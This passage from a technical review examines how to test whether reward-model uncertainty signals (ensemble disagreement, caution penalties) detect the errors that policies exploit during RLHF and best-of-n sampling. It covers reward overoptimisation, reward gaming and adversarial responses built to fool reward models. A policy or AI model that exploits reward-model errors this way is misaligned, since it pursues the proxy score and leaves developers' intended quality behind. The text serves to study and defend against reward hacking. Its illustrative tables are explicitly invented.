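Finally, the correlation is with the gold score, not with the proxy's error. Return to the simple case where each reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and let the two models have equally large noise. The difference $r_1 - r_2$ then has a correlation of 0.71 with the first model's overstatement and zero with the gold score. Subtracting a perfect estimate of the overstatement would recover the gold score exactly, although that estimate too would be uncorrelated with the gold score. The −0.05 is therefore no reason to think that an uncertainty penalty adds noise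 on ordinary responses. (The distinction matters less on the adversarial responses. Bukharin and colleagues show that $r_1$ was similar there to its values on ordinary responses, so a very low gold score does imply a large overstatement.)

The ablation by Bukharin and colleagues is more informative about disagreement itself. They counted an attack as a strict success if the first reward model scored the response above the starting policy's average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. When they weighted the two reward models equally, so that the policy maximised plain disagreement, the rate fell to 16%. Most of the responses with extreme disagreement were therefore not terrible. They had expected this, because two reward models can both give a response a high score and differ only on how high.

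Adversarial responses also differ from the ones that ordinary optimisation produces. The baseline was a policy trained on the proxy's score for three times as many steps as gave the best result. Only about 3% of its responses on the same prompts met the strict criterion. Many of its responses were good but had minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Flagging the adversarial responses shows that a signal can catch gross failures, but a developer whose policy is drifting towards excessive formatting would need to test the signal on responses with that flaw.

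### Does penalising uncertainty raise the gold score?

Many studies skip these measurements and instead subtract the uncertainty from the reward, optimise against the result, and check whether the final gold score rises. Developers care about that outcome, and the test covers every step from signal to policy. But the gold score can rise for reasons other than error detection.

Coste and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind. They trained ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in random seed, and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If four members score a response correctly and the fifth overrates it by $\delta$, the average rises by $0.2\delta$ and the variance by $0.16\delta^2$. With the multiple of 0.5 that they used for best-of-n sampling, the variance penalty is $0.08\delta^2$.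 This outweighs the rise in the average only when $\delta$ exceeds 2.5, so smaller errors still leave the combined score too high.

In best-of-n sampling, all three methods beat the single reward models, with final gold scores up to about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with a quarter of the labels wrong. The plain average uses no uncertainty, so much of the gain must come from something else. In the simple noise model, averaging five members raises the selected response's expected gold score by 29% for every n, if each member's noise is independent of the others' and has the same variance as the gold score. Members of real ensembles share some errors, so averaging will help less than this for the same amount of noise.

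With clean labels, none of the three methods overoptimised. With noisy labels, the plain average overoptimised, but the penalised score and the third method did not. The difference between the plain average and the penalised score is evidence that penalising disagreement helped on some of the responses that the average overrated.

The results with PPO are harder to interpret. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

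An uncertainty penalty may act like a KL penalty. If disagreement grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, subtracting it discourages movement whether or not the proxy is wrong. With noisy labels, the plain average reached its best final score at a KL weight of 0.1, while the two methods that use disagreement did so at 0.01, which fits this explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the single reward models also did best at 0.01. To separate this effect from error detection, a tester could optimise against the plain average and the penalised score, each at a range of KL weights, and compare their gold scores at the same measured distance from the starting policy.

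Zhang and colleagues trained policies using reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, and three people decided the cases where it declared a tie or changed its answer when the order was swapped. The policy trained with last-layer uncertainty subtracted from each response's reward beat the plain PPO policy on 50% of 100 Reddit posts and lost on 30%. On 200 HH-RLHF prompts, it won 33.5% and lost 27%. The rest were ties. The standard errors of these leads are about 9 and 5.5 percentage points, so only the lead on Reddit posts is clearly more than chance.

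Their main method, AdvPO, had a larger lead on Reddit, 75% to 18%. But AdvPO bases its penalty on the uncertainty of the policy's average embedding, measured relative to the average embedding of a set of good reference responses, rather than on the uncertainty of each response. If the embeddings of two unusual responses differ from the reference in opposite directions, those differences can cancel out in the average. AdvPO's success therefore doesn't show whether the signal can pick out individual errors.

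The reference responses also contribute to AdvPO's lead. Against a version of PPO that used them without uncertainty, the lead was smaller, at 55% to 39%, which is less than two standard errors. The choice of checkpoint may have helped too. Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, but for AdvPO they looked for a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. The checkpoint with the highest proxy reward tends to be overoptimised, so some of AdvPO's advantage could come from stopping earlier.

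### Caution and the appeal of typical answers

A recent method shows more clearly how a penalty can work without detecting the proxy's errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features for a response. They use the squared prediction error as the uncertainty, which should be low on responses like those the network was trained on and high on others. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states where such a network predicts badly.

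The predictor was trained on the language model's own answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty was then used for best-of-n sampling on three sets of questions with checkable answers, including MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

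| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Adding the penalty to the reward model helps on all three sets. On GSM8K at n = 512, it raises accuracy by 9.6 points, but choosing the response with the lowest penalty alone gives 8.8 of those points. On the other two sets, the penalty does better alone than combined with the reward score. Selection by penalty alone doesn't use the reward score, so its accuracy can't come from detecting errors in that score. It picks typical answers, which are more often correct on these questions.

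Part of the reason, according to Yu and colleagues, is that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some don't follow the format the prompt asks for, and the penalty filters those out. They give examples from two questions, with 1,000 responses to each. On one question, the reward model's top-ranked response is long, wrong and wrongly formatted, and the combined score ranks it 996th. On the other, the combined score's top-ranked response is short, correct and in the right format, and the reward model ranks it 976th. A few lines of code that discard wrongly formatted answers might achieve much of the same gain, but the comparisons don't include that baseline.

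The predictor is trained on samples from the language model, which stand in for the reward model's own training distribution. The penalty therefore measures how far a response is from what the language model usually writes. A response can be far from that and still be well covered by the preference data, or close to it and poorly covered. The accompanying theorem shows that caution beats best-of-n sampling in a simplified linear setting, but it assumes that the reward model is exactly right along familiar directions and wrong only along unfamiliar ones. A test of the signal has to establish whether errors are distributed that way.

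Some measures of novelty work better than others. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the penalty alone reached 72.9% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 79.8% for the original version in the same experiment. The reward model's features evidently contain information that helps identify correct answers, though this could be information about the answers' format.

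Where the reward model has already been badly overoptimised, as on BigBench-Hard at n = 512, almost any disruption to the selection will help. Even adding random noise to the scores would undo some of the damage, because it would make the choice more like a random draw. A simple control is to shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the sizes of the penalties but breaks their connection to particular responses, so any gain that remains did not come from detecting errors.

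The experiment by Yu and colleagues also produced the data for a direct test. The data include up to 512 responses to each question, each with a reward score, a penalty and a record of whether its answer is correct. One could take only the correctly formatted responses that the reward model scores highly, and use AUROC to measure how well the penalty separates wrong answers from right ones within each question.

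## Isolating errors caused by missing preference data

The error labels described so far mark every wrong ranking as an error, whatever its cause, so they don't show which errors are extrapolation errors, the ones caused by gaps in the preference data. An epistemic signal that detects every extrapolation error and nothing else can therefore get a mediocre AUROC. To test such a signal fairly, testers need to know which errors the missing data would have prevented.

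### Four causes of error

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used Sudoku to produce three causes of error separately. Their reward model was a small classifier that estimated the probability that a completed grid was valid, and they trained a second network to complete grids that the classifier would score highly. They didn't need a gold model because a program can check whether any grid is valid.

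One experiment on label noise used a training set of a million grids, in which 500 invalid grids were deliberately mislabelled as valid. These were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on similar test grids, but it classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 from a new sample as valid.

One experiment studied a spurious cue by using training data in which 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a digit in the bottom row. The classifier could label nearly every training grid correctly by checking only that row. Early in its training, the second network produced many grids without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, but the classifier gave them an average score of 0.98 out of 1.

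To study missing data, they trained the classifier only on grids ending in 1. It then accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, and 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits. This is the only one of the three experiments in which the errors are on a kind of input that the training data left out. Several classifiers trained on these grids would have a reason to disagree about a grid ending in 5, because nothing in the data settles how to treat it. In the other two experiments, the data would push every classifier towards the same mistake. (Pang and colleagues did not train ensembles, so this is a prediction.)

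Their missing-data result also shows the problem with pooling. On those 2,000 invalid grids, a detector that flags every grid not ending in 1 has an AUROC of 0.87 for the classifier's errors. But among the grids ending in other digits, its AUROC is 0.5, because it flags all of them and so can't separate the 659 errors from the 341 correct rejections.

The fourth cause is a reward model that cannot represent the preference. If it reads only the first 500 words of a response, it can't learn to penalise a contradiction at the end, however many comparisons it is trained on. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls uncertainty about the choice of model "model uncertainty" and uncertainty about which version of that model is best "approximation uncertainty", and counts both as epistemic. But the resulting errors can look like noise, because responses the reward model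 can't tell apart get different labels. In a simple example in *Position* (2025), a deep ensemble's average prediction was biased. The bias raised the ensemble's estimate of noise (aleatoric uncertainty), although the data contained almost none, while its epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Testers therefore can't use the ensemble's split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to sort errors by cause.

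Whether an error comes from missing data also depends on which data one would add. The classifier would not learn how to treat a grid ending in 5 from a million more grids ending in 1. But the bottom-row cue would stop working if the training data included enough invalid grids without a repeat. Young (2026) makes this point formally in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. He constructs a case where the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic but no amount of training data reduces it, and argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. To test for extrapolation errors, one should therefore specify the missing data and then add it.

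### Withholding a slice of the data and restoring it

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) retrained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. More data should have reduced epistemic uncertainty and left aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but aleatoric estimates rose in every model and epistemic estimates didn't always fall. The experiment varied the amount of data but not what it covered. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* reversed some training preferences to simulate noise and used unfamiliar domains to simulate missing data, but it didn't add data from those domains to see which errors would disappear.

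The closest published design is in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023). They trained reward models on one kind of instruction, tested them on another, and compared them with models trained on up to 650 examples of the second kind. A reward model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of US history questions, and one trained on history was right on about 97%. If the history model was right wherever the Python model was, an assumption behind their metric, it corrected about 13 of the Python model's 16 errors per 100 questions.

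Clymer and colleagues used the comparison to measure how well reward models generalise. They also measured calibration, but not whether an uncertainty signal was higher on the errors that the second model corrected. They usually trained the second model only on the new kind of data, so it lacked the first model's training examples as well as having new ones. No published study appears to have tested an uncertainty signal using a comparison without this confound, so the method below is a proposal.

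1. Relabel every comparison in a preference dataset with a gold model, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
2. Choose a slice, such as a topic, a language or a response attribute, and remove all of its comparisons. For an attribute such as bulleted lists, remove every pair in which either response has it.
3. Train the proxy on what remains. Train a twin in the same way from the same pre-trained model, but replace some of its ordinary comparisons with comparisons from the slice, so that both train on the same number.
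4. Test both on new prompts from the slice, leaving out pairs that the gold model scores almost equally.
5. Count as extrapolation errors the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and the twin ranks correctly.

Relabelling removes annotator noise, and the twin will also get wrong any preference that the proxy's architecture can't represent. A spurious cue that predicts the labels throughout the data, including the slice, will mislead the twin too. If the cue fails in the slice, the twin can learn this, and the proxy's error counts as one caused by missing data.

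Suppose a tester runs this with two withheld topics, law and cooking, and 1,000 test pairs for each. These counts are invented:

| | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | 880 |
| Proxy wrong, twin right | 240 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Proxy right, twin wrong | 40 | 30 |

An ordinary error label would include 340 errors on law, but the twin corrects only 240 of them. If a signal has an AUROC of 0.75 for those 240 and 0.5 for the other 100, its AUROC for all 340 is 0.68.

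Some of the twin's 240 corrections may be due to chance rather than missing data, since two reward models that differ only in random seed also rank some pairs differently. The twin gets 40 law pairs wrong that the proxy gets right, so perhaps 40 of its corrections are also chance. On cooking, the twin makes as many new mistakes as corrections, which suggests that withholding the topic did no harm. To remove most of these chance corrections, the tester can train several proxies and several twins, and keep only the pairs that most proxies get wrong and most twins get right.

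The 100 law pairs that both models rank wrongly are harder to interpret, because the twin may have had too few law comparisons to learn from. If a twin trained on twice as many law comparisons ranks some of these pairs correctly, missing data caused those errors too.

The cooking pairs penalise signals that respond only to novelty. Suppose the test also includes 1,000 pairs on familiar topics, 910 of which the proxy ranks correctly, and a detector flags every pair from a withheld topic. With only the law and familiar pairs, its AUROC for the 240 extrapolation errors is 0.79. Including the correctly ranked cooking pairs lowers it to 0.68, and leaving out the familiar pairs lowers it to 0.5.

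A signal that measures degrees of novelty could still do well if law is further from the training data than cooking. The tester should therefore include a slice that is very unlike the training data but that the proxy handles well. For example, Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model on ordinary Python problems and tested it on an altered Python syntax, where it reached 96% of the accuracy of the model trained on that syntax.

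In some of their datasets, a feature of the prompt gave away the right answer, so a model trained on them could succeed by learning only that feature. They built cleaned versions to avoid this. The twin in the proposed design could have the same problem, so the tester can check it on law questions from a second source.

### Why shared errors don't show up as disagreement

Even if all the errors come from missing data, an ensemble may not disagree about them. Write the error of member $k$ on a response as a part $c$ that all members share and a part $d_k$ of its own:

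$$e_k = c + d_k, \qquad \bar e = c + \bar d, \qquad e_k - \bar e = d_k - \bar d .$$

Disagreement depends only on the differences on the right, where $c$ cancels. If five members overrate a response by 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points, their standard deviation is 0.16 and their average is 2 points too high. If their errors are instead −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the average is correct.

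Adding members doesn't help with the shared part. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average's error, for $K$ members whose own parts are independent of one another and of $c$, as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_k)}{K}.$$

If both variances on the right are 1, the total is 1.2 with five members and 1.01 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1. A hundred members then reduce the variance only about as much as two members with independent errors would.

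They also prove that no one can determine $c$ from the members' scores alone. Suppose every member scores confident-sounding answers two points higher than hesitant ones. The confident answers may be two points better, or every member may overrate them by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything computed from them. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

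Disagreement can fail to detect errors even when the members share no error. Suppose the $d_k$ are normal and independent, with the same variance for every member and every input. Their average and spread are then statistically independent, so strong disagreement on a response gives no information about how wrong the members' average is, and disagreement has an AUROC of 0.5. The same is true with a shared part $c$, as long as $c$ is independent of the $d_k$.

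Disagreement can detect the average's errors in this model only if its typical size varies between inputs and the errors are larger where it is larger. For example, suppose the members' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the inputs, which the data settle well, and 2 on the other half, which they leave open. The ensemble is large enough to measure this spread exactly. The proxy is a separate model with the same kind of errors, and an error means a score more than one point off. This gives the following results for three kinds of shared error:

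| Standard deviation of the shared error | Error rate, settled inputs | Error rate, open inputs | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 5% | 62% | 0.82 |
| 2 everywhere | 63% | 72% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 on settled inputs, 2 on open inputs | 16% | 72% | 0.79 |

In the second row, large shared errors occur where the members agree, so disagreement doesn't detect them. In the last row, the shared errors are just as large on the open inputs, but they occur mostly where the members also disagree, so disagreement detects errors almost as well as it does with no shared error. Disagreement can indicate where shared errors are likely, even though it doesn't measure them.

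Experiments are needed to tell whether real ensembles resemble the second row or the last. Young gives a theoretical reason for pessimism: ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure. In his analysis, disagreement can fall to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, or it can reflect only the random starting weights, with its size set by the training settings.

### Ensembles from different pre-training runs

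Gleave and Irving blamed their weak results on ensemble members that shared a pre-trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether separate pre-training helps. They used their five pre-training runs to build some ensembles of five reward models with different pre-training seeds, and others whose five models differed only in fine-tuning seed.

Reward models disagreed more when they were pre-trained separately. Two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less and less similar, and rankings by models from different pre-training runs differed most.

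In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summary selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90% when they had different pre-training seeds. Under a second judge, which was not trained on the preference data, different pre-training seeds also had a significant advantage on Reddit summaries, but not on the helpfulness data.

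These gains came mostly from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the average, but this generally made little difference. The plain average was usually the best method or close to it. If disagreement had identified many of the responses that the average overrated, subtracting the standard deviation should have helped more.

They then looked for errors that the ensemble did not prevent, and found five. Policies trained for helpfulness began answering with lists, which appeared in about 50% of answers for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post also doubled. News summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

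These five errors don't all have the same cause. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the posts, so the reward models could have learned from the data to reward length and copying. The preference data show no such tendency for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy can produce outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Training a twin with extra comparisons between lists and ordinary paragraphs could test whether this explains the list error.

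The policies in this experiment maximised the average score, so the results show that averaging didn't stop these habits, but not how much the reward models disagreed on the outputs. Two of the five helpfulness policies used lists less than the others, so their reward models may have disagreed with the rest. Calculating an AUROC for the overrated lists would show how well the ensemble's disagreement detects them.

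Pre-training itself may be a source of shared errors. Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models tended to make the same mistakes as a rule that prefers the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability. Across their tests, the reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of examples and with the correct answers on 66%. One possible explanation they give is that features common in pre-training text are easier for a reward model to learn, though they call their evidence for this weak. Models pre-trained on text from the same source would probably share this tendency even if their seeds differed.

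*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which an ensemble reveals, and an invisible part, and concludes that the visible share grows with scale. But that result is for language models in general, and would be reassuring about extrapolation errors only if it also held for reward models and unfamiliar inputs.

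### How far search can exploit a shared error

Afrin and Shihab also calculate what a shared error costs when best-of-n sampling searches for high scores. They assume that the members' scores are on a common scale and that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a known variance (a "sub-Gaussian" condition). Let $v$ be that variance for the ensemble average, and $\bar b$ the average offset for the prompt. Then the expected overstatement of the selected response is at most

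$$\bar b + \sqrt{2 v \log n},$$

and its expected loss in quality compared with the best of the n responses is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$.

Suppose the errors are normal, each member's error has a variance of 1, half of that variance is shared across members, and the offset is zero. With n = 32, the bound on overstatement is 2.63 points for one reward model and 2.04 for five, and an unlimited number of members would lower it only to 1.86. These bounds can be loose. In simulations with normal errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

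The sub-Gaussian condition excludes the rare, very large errors that make overoptimisation most damaging. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that knowing the covariance of the errors does not establish the condition, and that the condition can fail when a policy keeps changing in response to the reward model. Their bounds also require $v$, which can't be calculated from the members' scores because it depends on $c$.

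A tester can estimate $v$ with a gold model, but the gold model's own errors then look like shared errors. If it underrates a response by one point, every member seems to overrate that response by one more point than it really does. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a gold score with noise of variance 1 produced an estimate of 1.63. A tester can avoid this bias by using two gold scores with independent errors, subtracting each from the members' scores separately, and taking the covariance of the two results. In the simulation, this gave about 0.62.

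Independent gold scores are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible gold models. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank responses in opposite orders. On mathematics, where a program can check the answers, the two-gold method gave a valid guarantee with 80 prompts, but it was too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 prompts.

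They also tested ensembles of public reward models and found that four models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. This figure relies on a single learned gold model, so noise in the gold scores may make the models' errors look more shared than they are.

In another test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 12 questions, and subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the average before choosing gave one on 13. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit from the penalty.

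### Reporting shared errors separately

A single AUROC averages over errors that the members share and errors that only some of them make. With gold labels, a tester can separate the two by counting how many members rank each pair wrongly. Suppose the proxy in the earlier example belongs to an ensemble of five, all trained without the law comparisons. The proxy's 340 errors on law might divide like this (again, the counts are invented):

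| | Twin corrects it | Twin repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Only some members wrong | 90 | 20 |
| All five members wrong | 150 | 80 |

If the five members each erred on 34% of pairs independently, all five would be wrong on about 5 pairs in 1,000. They are actually all wrong on 230, so most of these errors are shared. Some pairs are harder than others, which raises the number of unanimous errors even without a common bias. This number also falls as members are added, so comparisons between ensembles should use the same number of members.

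The 80 pairs in the bottom right corner don't count against disagreement as an epistemic signal, unless a twin with more law data would correct them. The 150 pairs to their left do count against it, because these errors come from missing data and the ensemble is unanimously wrong about them. If disagreement has an AUROC of 0.85 for the 90 partly shared extrapolation errors and 0.5 for these 150, its overall AUROC for extrapolation errors is 0.63. Disagreement then looks like a weak signal for all extrapolation errors, although it is a good signal for the 90 and useless for the 150.

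The tester should compare the unanimous errors with pairs that all five members rank correctly. Comparing them with all correct pairs would be unfair, because the proxy is right on some pairs where other members are wrong, and disagreement tends to be higher on those. When both groups are unanimous, a signal can score above 0.5 only if the spread of the members' margins, or something else about the input, differs between the groups.

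This comparison matters most for a developer who subtracts disagreement from the reward, because a larger share of the overrated responses that remain after training will be ones that all the members overrate. An AUROC measured mostly on errors that only some members make would overstate how well disagreement can detect errors that they all make.

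## Sample size, tuning and reporting

### How precise an AUROC is

In 1982 radiologists were using AUROC to compare scanners, mostly without error bars. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for its standard error. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct cases,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\,n_c}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

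$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random errors both have higher uncertainty than a random correct case. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one random error has higher uncertainty than two random correct cases.

Take a test with 50 errors, 450 correct cases and an AUROC of 0.70. Then $Q_1$ is 0.538, $Q_2$ is 0.576, and

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 49 \times 0.0485 + 449 \times 0.0865}{22{,}500}} = 0.043.$$

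The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.62 to 0.78. A signal at the bottom of that range is barely useful, and one at the top would be among the best published. (The approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are slightly cautious here. If the uncertainties of errors and correct cases followed normal distributions of equal width, the standard error would be 0.039.)

About 94% of the variance comes from the last term, which is roughly $0.0865/n_e$. Adding correct cases does not shrink it:

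| Errors | Correct cases | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | 0.094 | 0.52–0.88 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.043 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 0.042 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 200 | 300 | 0.024 | 0.65–0.75 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.021 | 0.66–0.74 |

Collecting four times as many errors roughly halves the standard error of the AUROC, while collecting ten times as many correct cases lowers it by only 0.001. A test set of 5,000 pairs is therefore less informative than its size suggests if the proxy is right on 99% of them, because it contains only 50 errors. At an error rate of 2%, collecting 200 errors takes about 10,000 pairs, and a within-group AUROC requires errors in each group.

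### Resampling whole prompts

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. If a prompt is confusing, the proxy may misjudge several of its responses, and the uncertainty may be high on all of them. If the 500 pairs come from 100 prompts with five pairs each, then in the extreme case all five pairs from a prompt have the same uncertainty and are either all right or all wrong. The test then contains only 10 independent errors and 90 independent correct cases, which raises its standard error from 0.043 to 0.096.

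Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error of a language model's average score changes when related questions are not treated as independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he allowed for shared passages. The same correction raised it by 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, and by 88% on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. A test that translates English pairs into French and German would have the same problem, because translations of the same pair are not independent.

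The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test set by sampling from the old one with replacement. The tester should sample prompts, not responses:

1. From a test set with $P$ prompts, draw $P$ prompts at random with replacement. A prompt may come up twice or not at all.
2. Include every response to each drawn prompt, with its uncertainty and error label. If a prompt comes up twice, include its responses twice.
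3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this procedure on simulated blood tests of pigs, with six samples from each of 100 animals. When samples from the same animal had a correlation of about 0.45 after accounting for infection, the intervals from resampling individual samples contained the true AUROC only 74% to 82% of the time, and this fell to 55% to 65% when the correlation was 0.98. Resampling whole animals gave about 94% coverage in every setting, close to the intended 95%. Also resampling the samples within each chosen animal made the intervals too wide when the correlation was close to zero, with 99% coverage.

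For a within-group AUROC, the tester resamples prompts separately in each group. If the claim is about new topics in general, even whole prompts are too small a unit to resample. A test on three withheld topics has only three independent units, however many prompts each topic contains, and three are too few for a useful interval. The tester can report the result for each topic separately without making a general claim.

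More responses per prompt help only up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance of the average score, but even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of it. Adding prompts also reduces the remaining third.

### Comparing two signals

Suppose a tester wants to know whether ensemble disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.75, beats the margin, with an AUROC of 0.70. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if the signals were tested on separate cases, each would need 652 errors and 652 correct cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test. Testing both signals on the same cases is better, but they warn that these numbers don't apply to that design.

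With the same cases, a run of easy errors raises both AUROCs, and much of the luck cancels in the difference:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimated AUROCs over repeated test sets. With standard errors of 0.043 each, the standard error of the difference is 0.061 if $\rho = 0$ and 0.027 if $\rho = 0.8$. The required number of errors falls in proportion to $1-\rho$, from 652 to about 130.

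The prompt bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. In each resample, the tester computes both AUROCs on the same prompts and records the difference. DeLong's test, the standard formula for comparing two AUROCs on the same cases, does not account for repeated prompts. *C-Reactive Protein-to-Albumin Ratio and Hospital-Recorded Mortality*, a study of kidney patients, used DeLong's test to compare blood markers, then bootstrapped whole patients because some had several hospital stays. It also repeated the comparison using only each patient's first stay. Keeping one pair per prompt is an equally easy check here. Testers who prefer a formula can use the code in *ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, which compares two signals on grouped cases.

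Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference between the estimates. AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.03, have overlapping 95% intervals, but they differ by 2.4 standard errors even if the estimates are independent. Gleave and Irving concluded from overlapping intervals that training ensemble members on different halves of the data made no significant difference. A paired comparison might have settled the question.

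### Variation that the bootstrap misses

A prompt bootstrap shows how the result might change with other prompts. It holds the trained reward models fixed, and it also holds the gold model fixed. Ignoring interactions, the variance of a reported AUROC is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gold}}}{G},$$

for $P$ prompts, $S$ training seeds and $G$ gold models. Suppose the prompts contribute a standard error of 0.02, and that the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds and 0.04 between gold models. With one seed and one gold model, the total standard error is 0.054. Ten times as many prompts lower it only to 0.050. Five seeds and three gold models, with the original prompts, lower it to 0.033.

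Results can vary more with the training seed than with the sample of test prompts. Gleave and Irving trained their 417-million-parameter reward model with five seeds and reported an accuracy on news of 61.4%, plus or minus 5.0 points. If that is the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean of five runs, the standard deviation between runs was about 4 points. The standard error from testing on 2,284 news comparisons is about 1 point. AUROC may vary less or more than accuracy, but one training run isn't enough to measure how much. *RewardUQ* compares dozens of configurations and doesn't describe repeating any with different seeds, so some of the smaller differences in its rankings may be due to seed variation. Repeating an ensemble with a new seed means retraining every member, since replacing one leaves most of the ensemble unchanged.

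The closest figures for the variation between gold models come from language models used as judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, decomposed the variance of an average safety score and attributed 43.8% of it to the choice among three judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributed more than 94% to differences in how generously judges score. Those percentages overstate the problem for AUROC, because a judge that scores every item one point lower changes the average score but not which pairs are misranked. Disagreement about particular items does change which pairs are misranked, and it made up 16.7% of the variance in Messing's data, not far below the 20.8% from differences between items in the same hazard category.

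Testers usually choose gold models deliberately, so two or three of them are not a random sample. Messing recommends reporting how sensitive the estimate is to such choices alongside the estimate itself. Here, that means giving the AUROC under each gold model.

### How tuning leaks

Most signals have settings, such as the size and learning rate of an ensemble, the constant $\lambda$ in a last-layer distance, or the weight in a penalised reward. If the tester tries several settings on the test cases and reports the best score, that score will be too high. Suppose 27 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the tester compares them on the same 50 errors and 450 correct cases, with a correlation of 0.8 between their estimated AUROCs. The best estimate will be about 0.74 on average. *RewardUQ* searched 27 combinations of settings for two of its methods and nine for the other two, but avoided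 this problem by choosing the settings on one dataset and reporting results on another.

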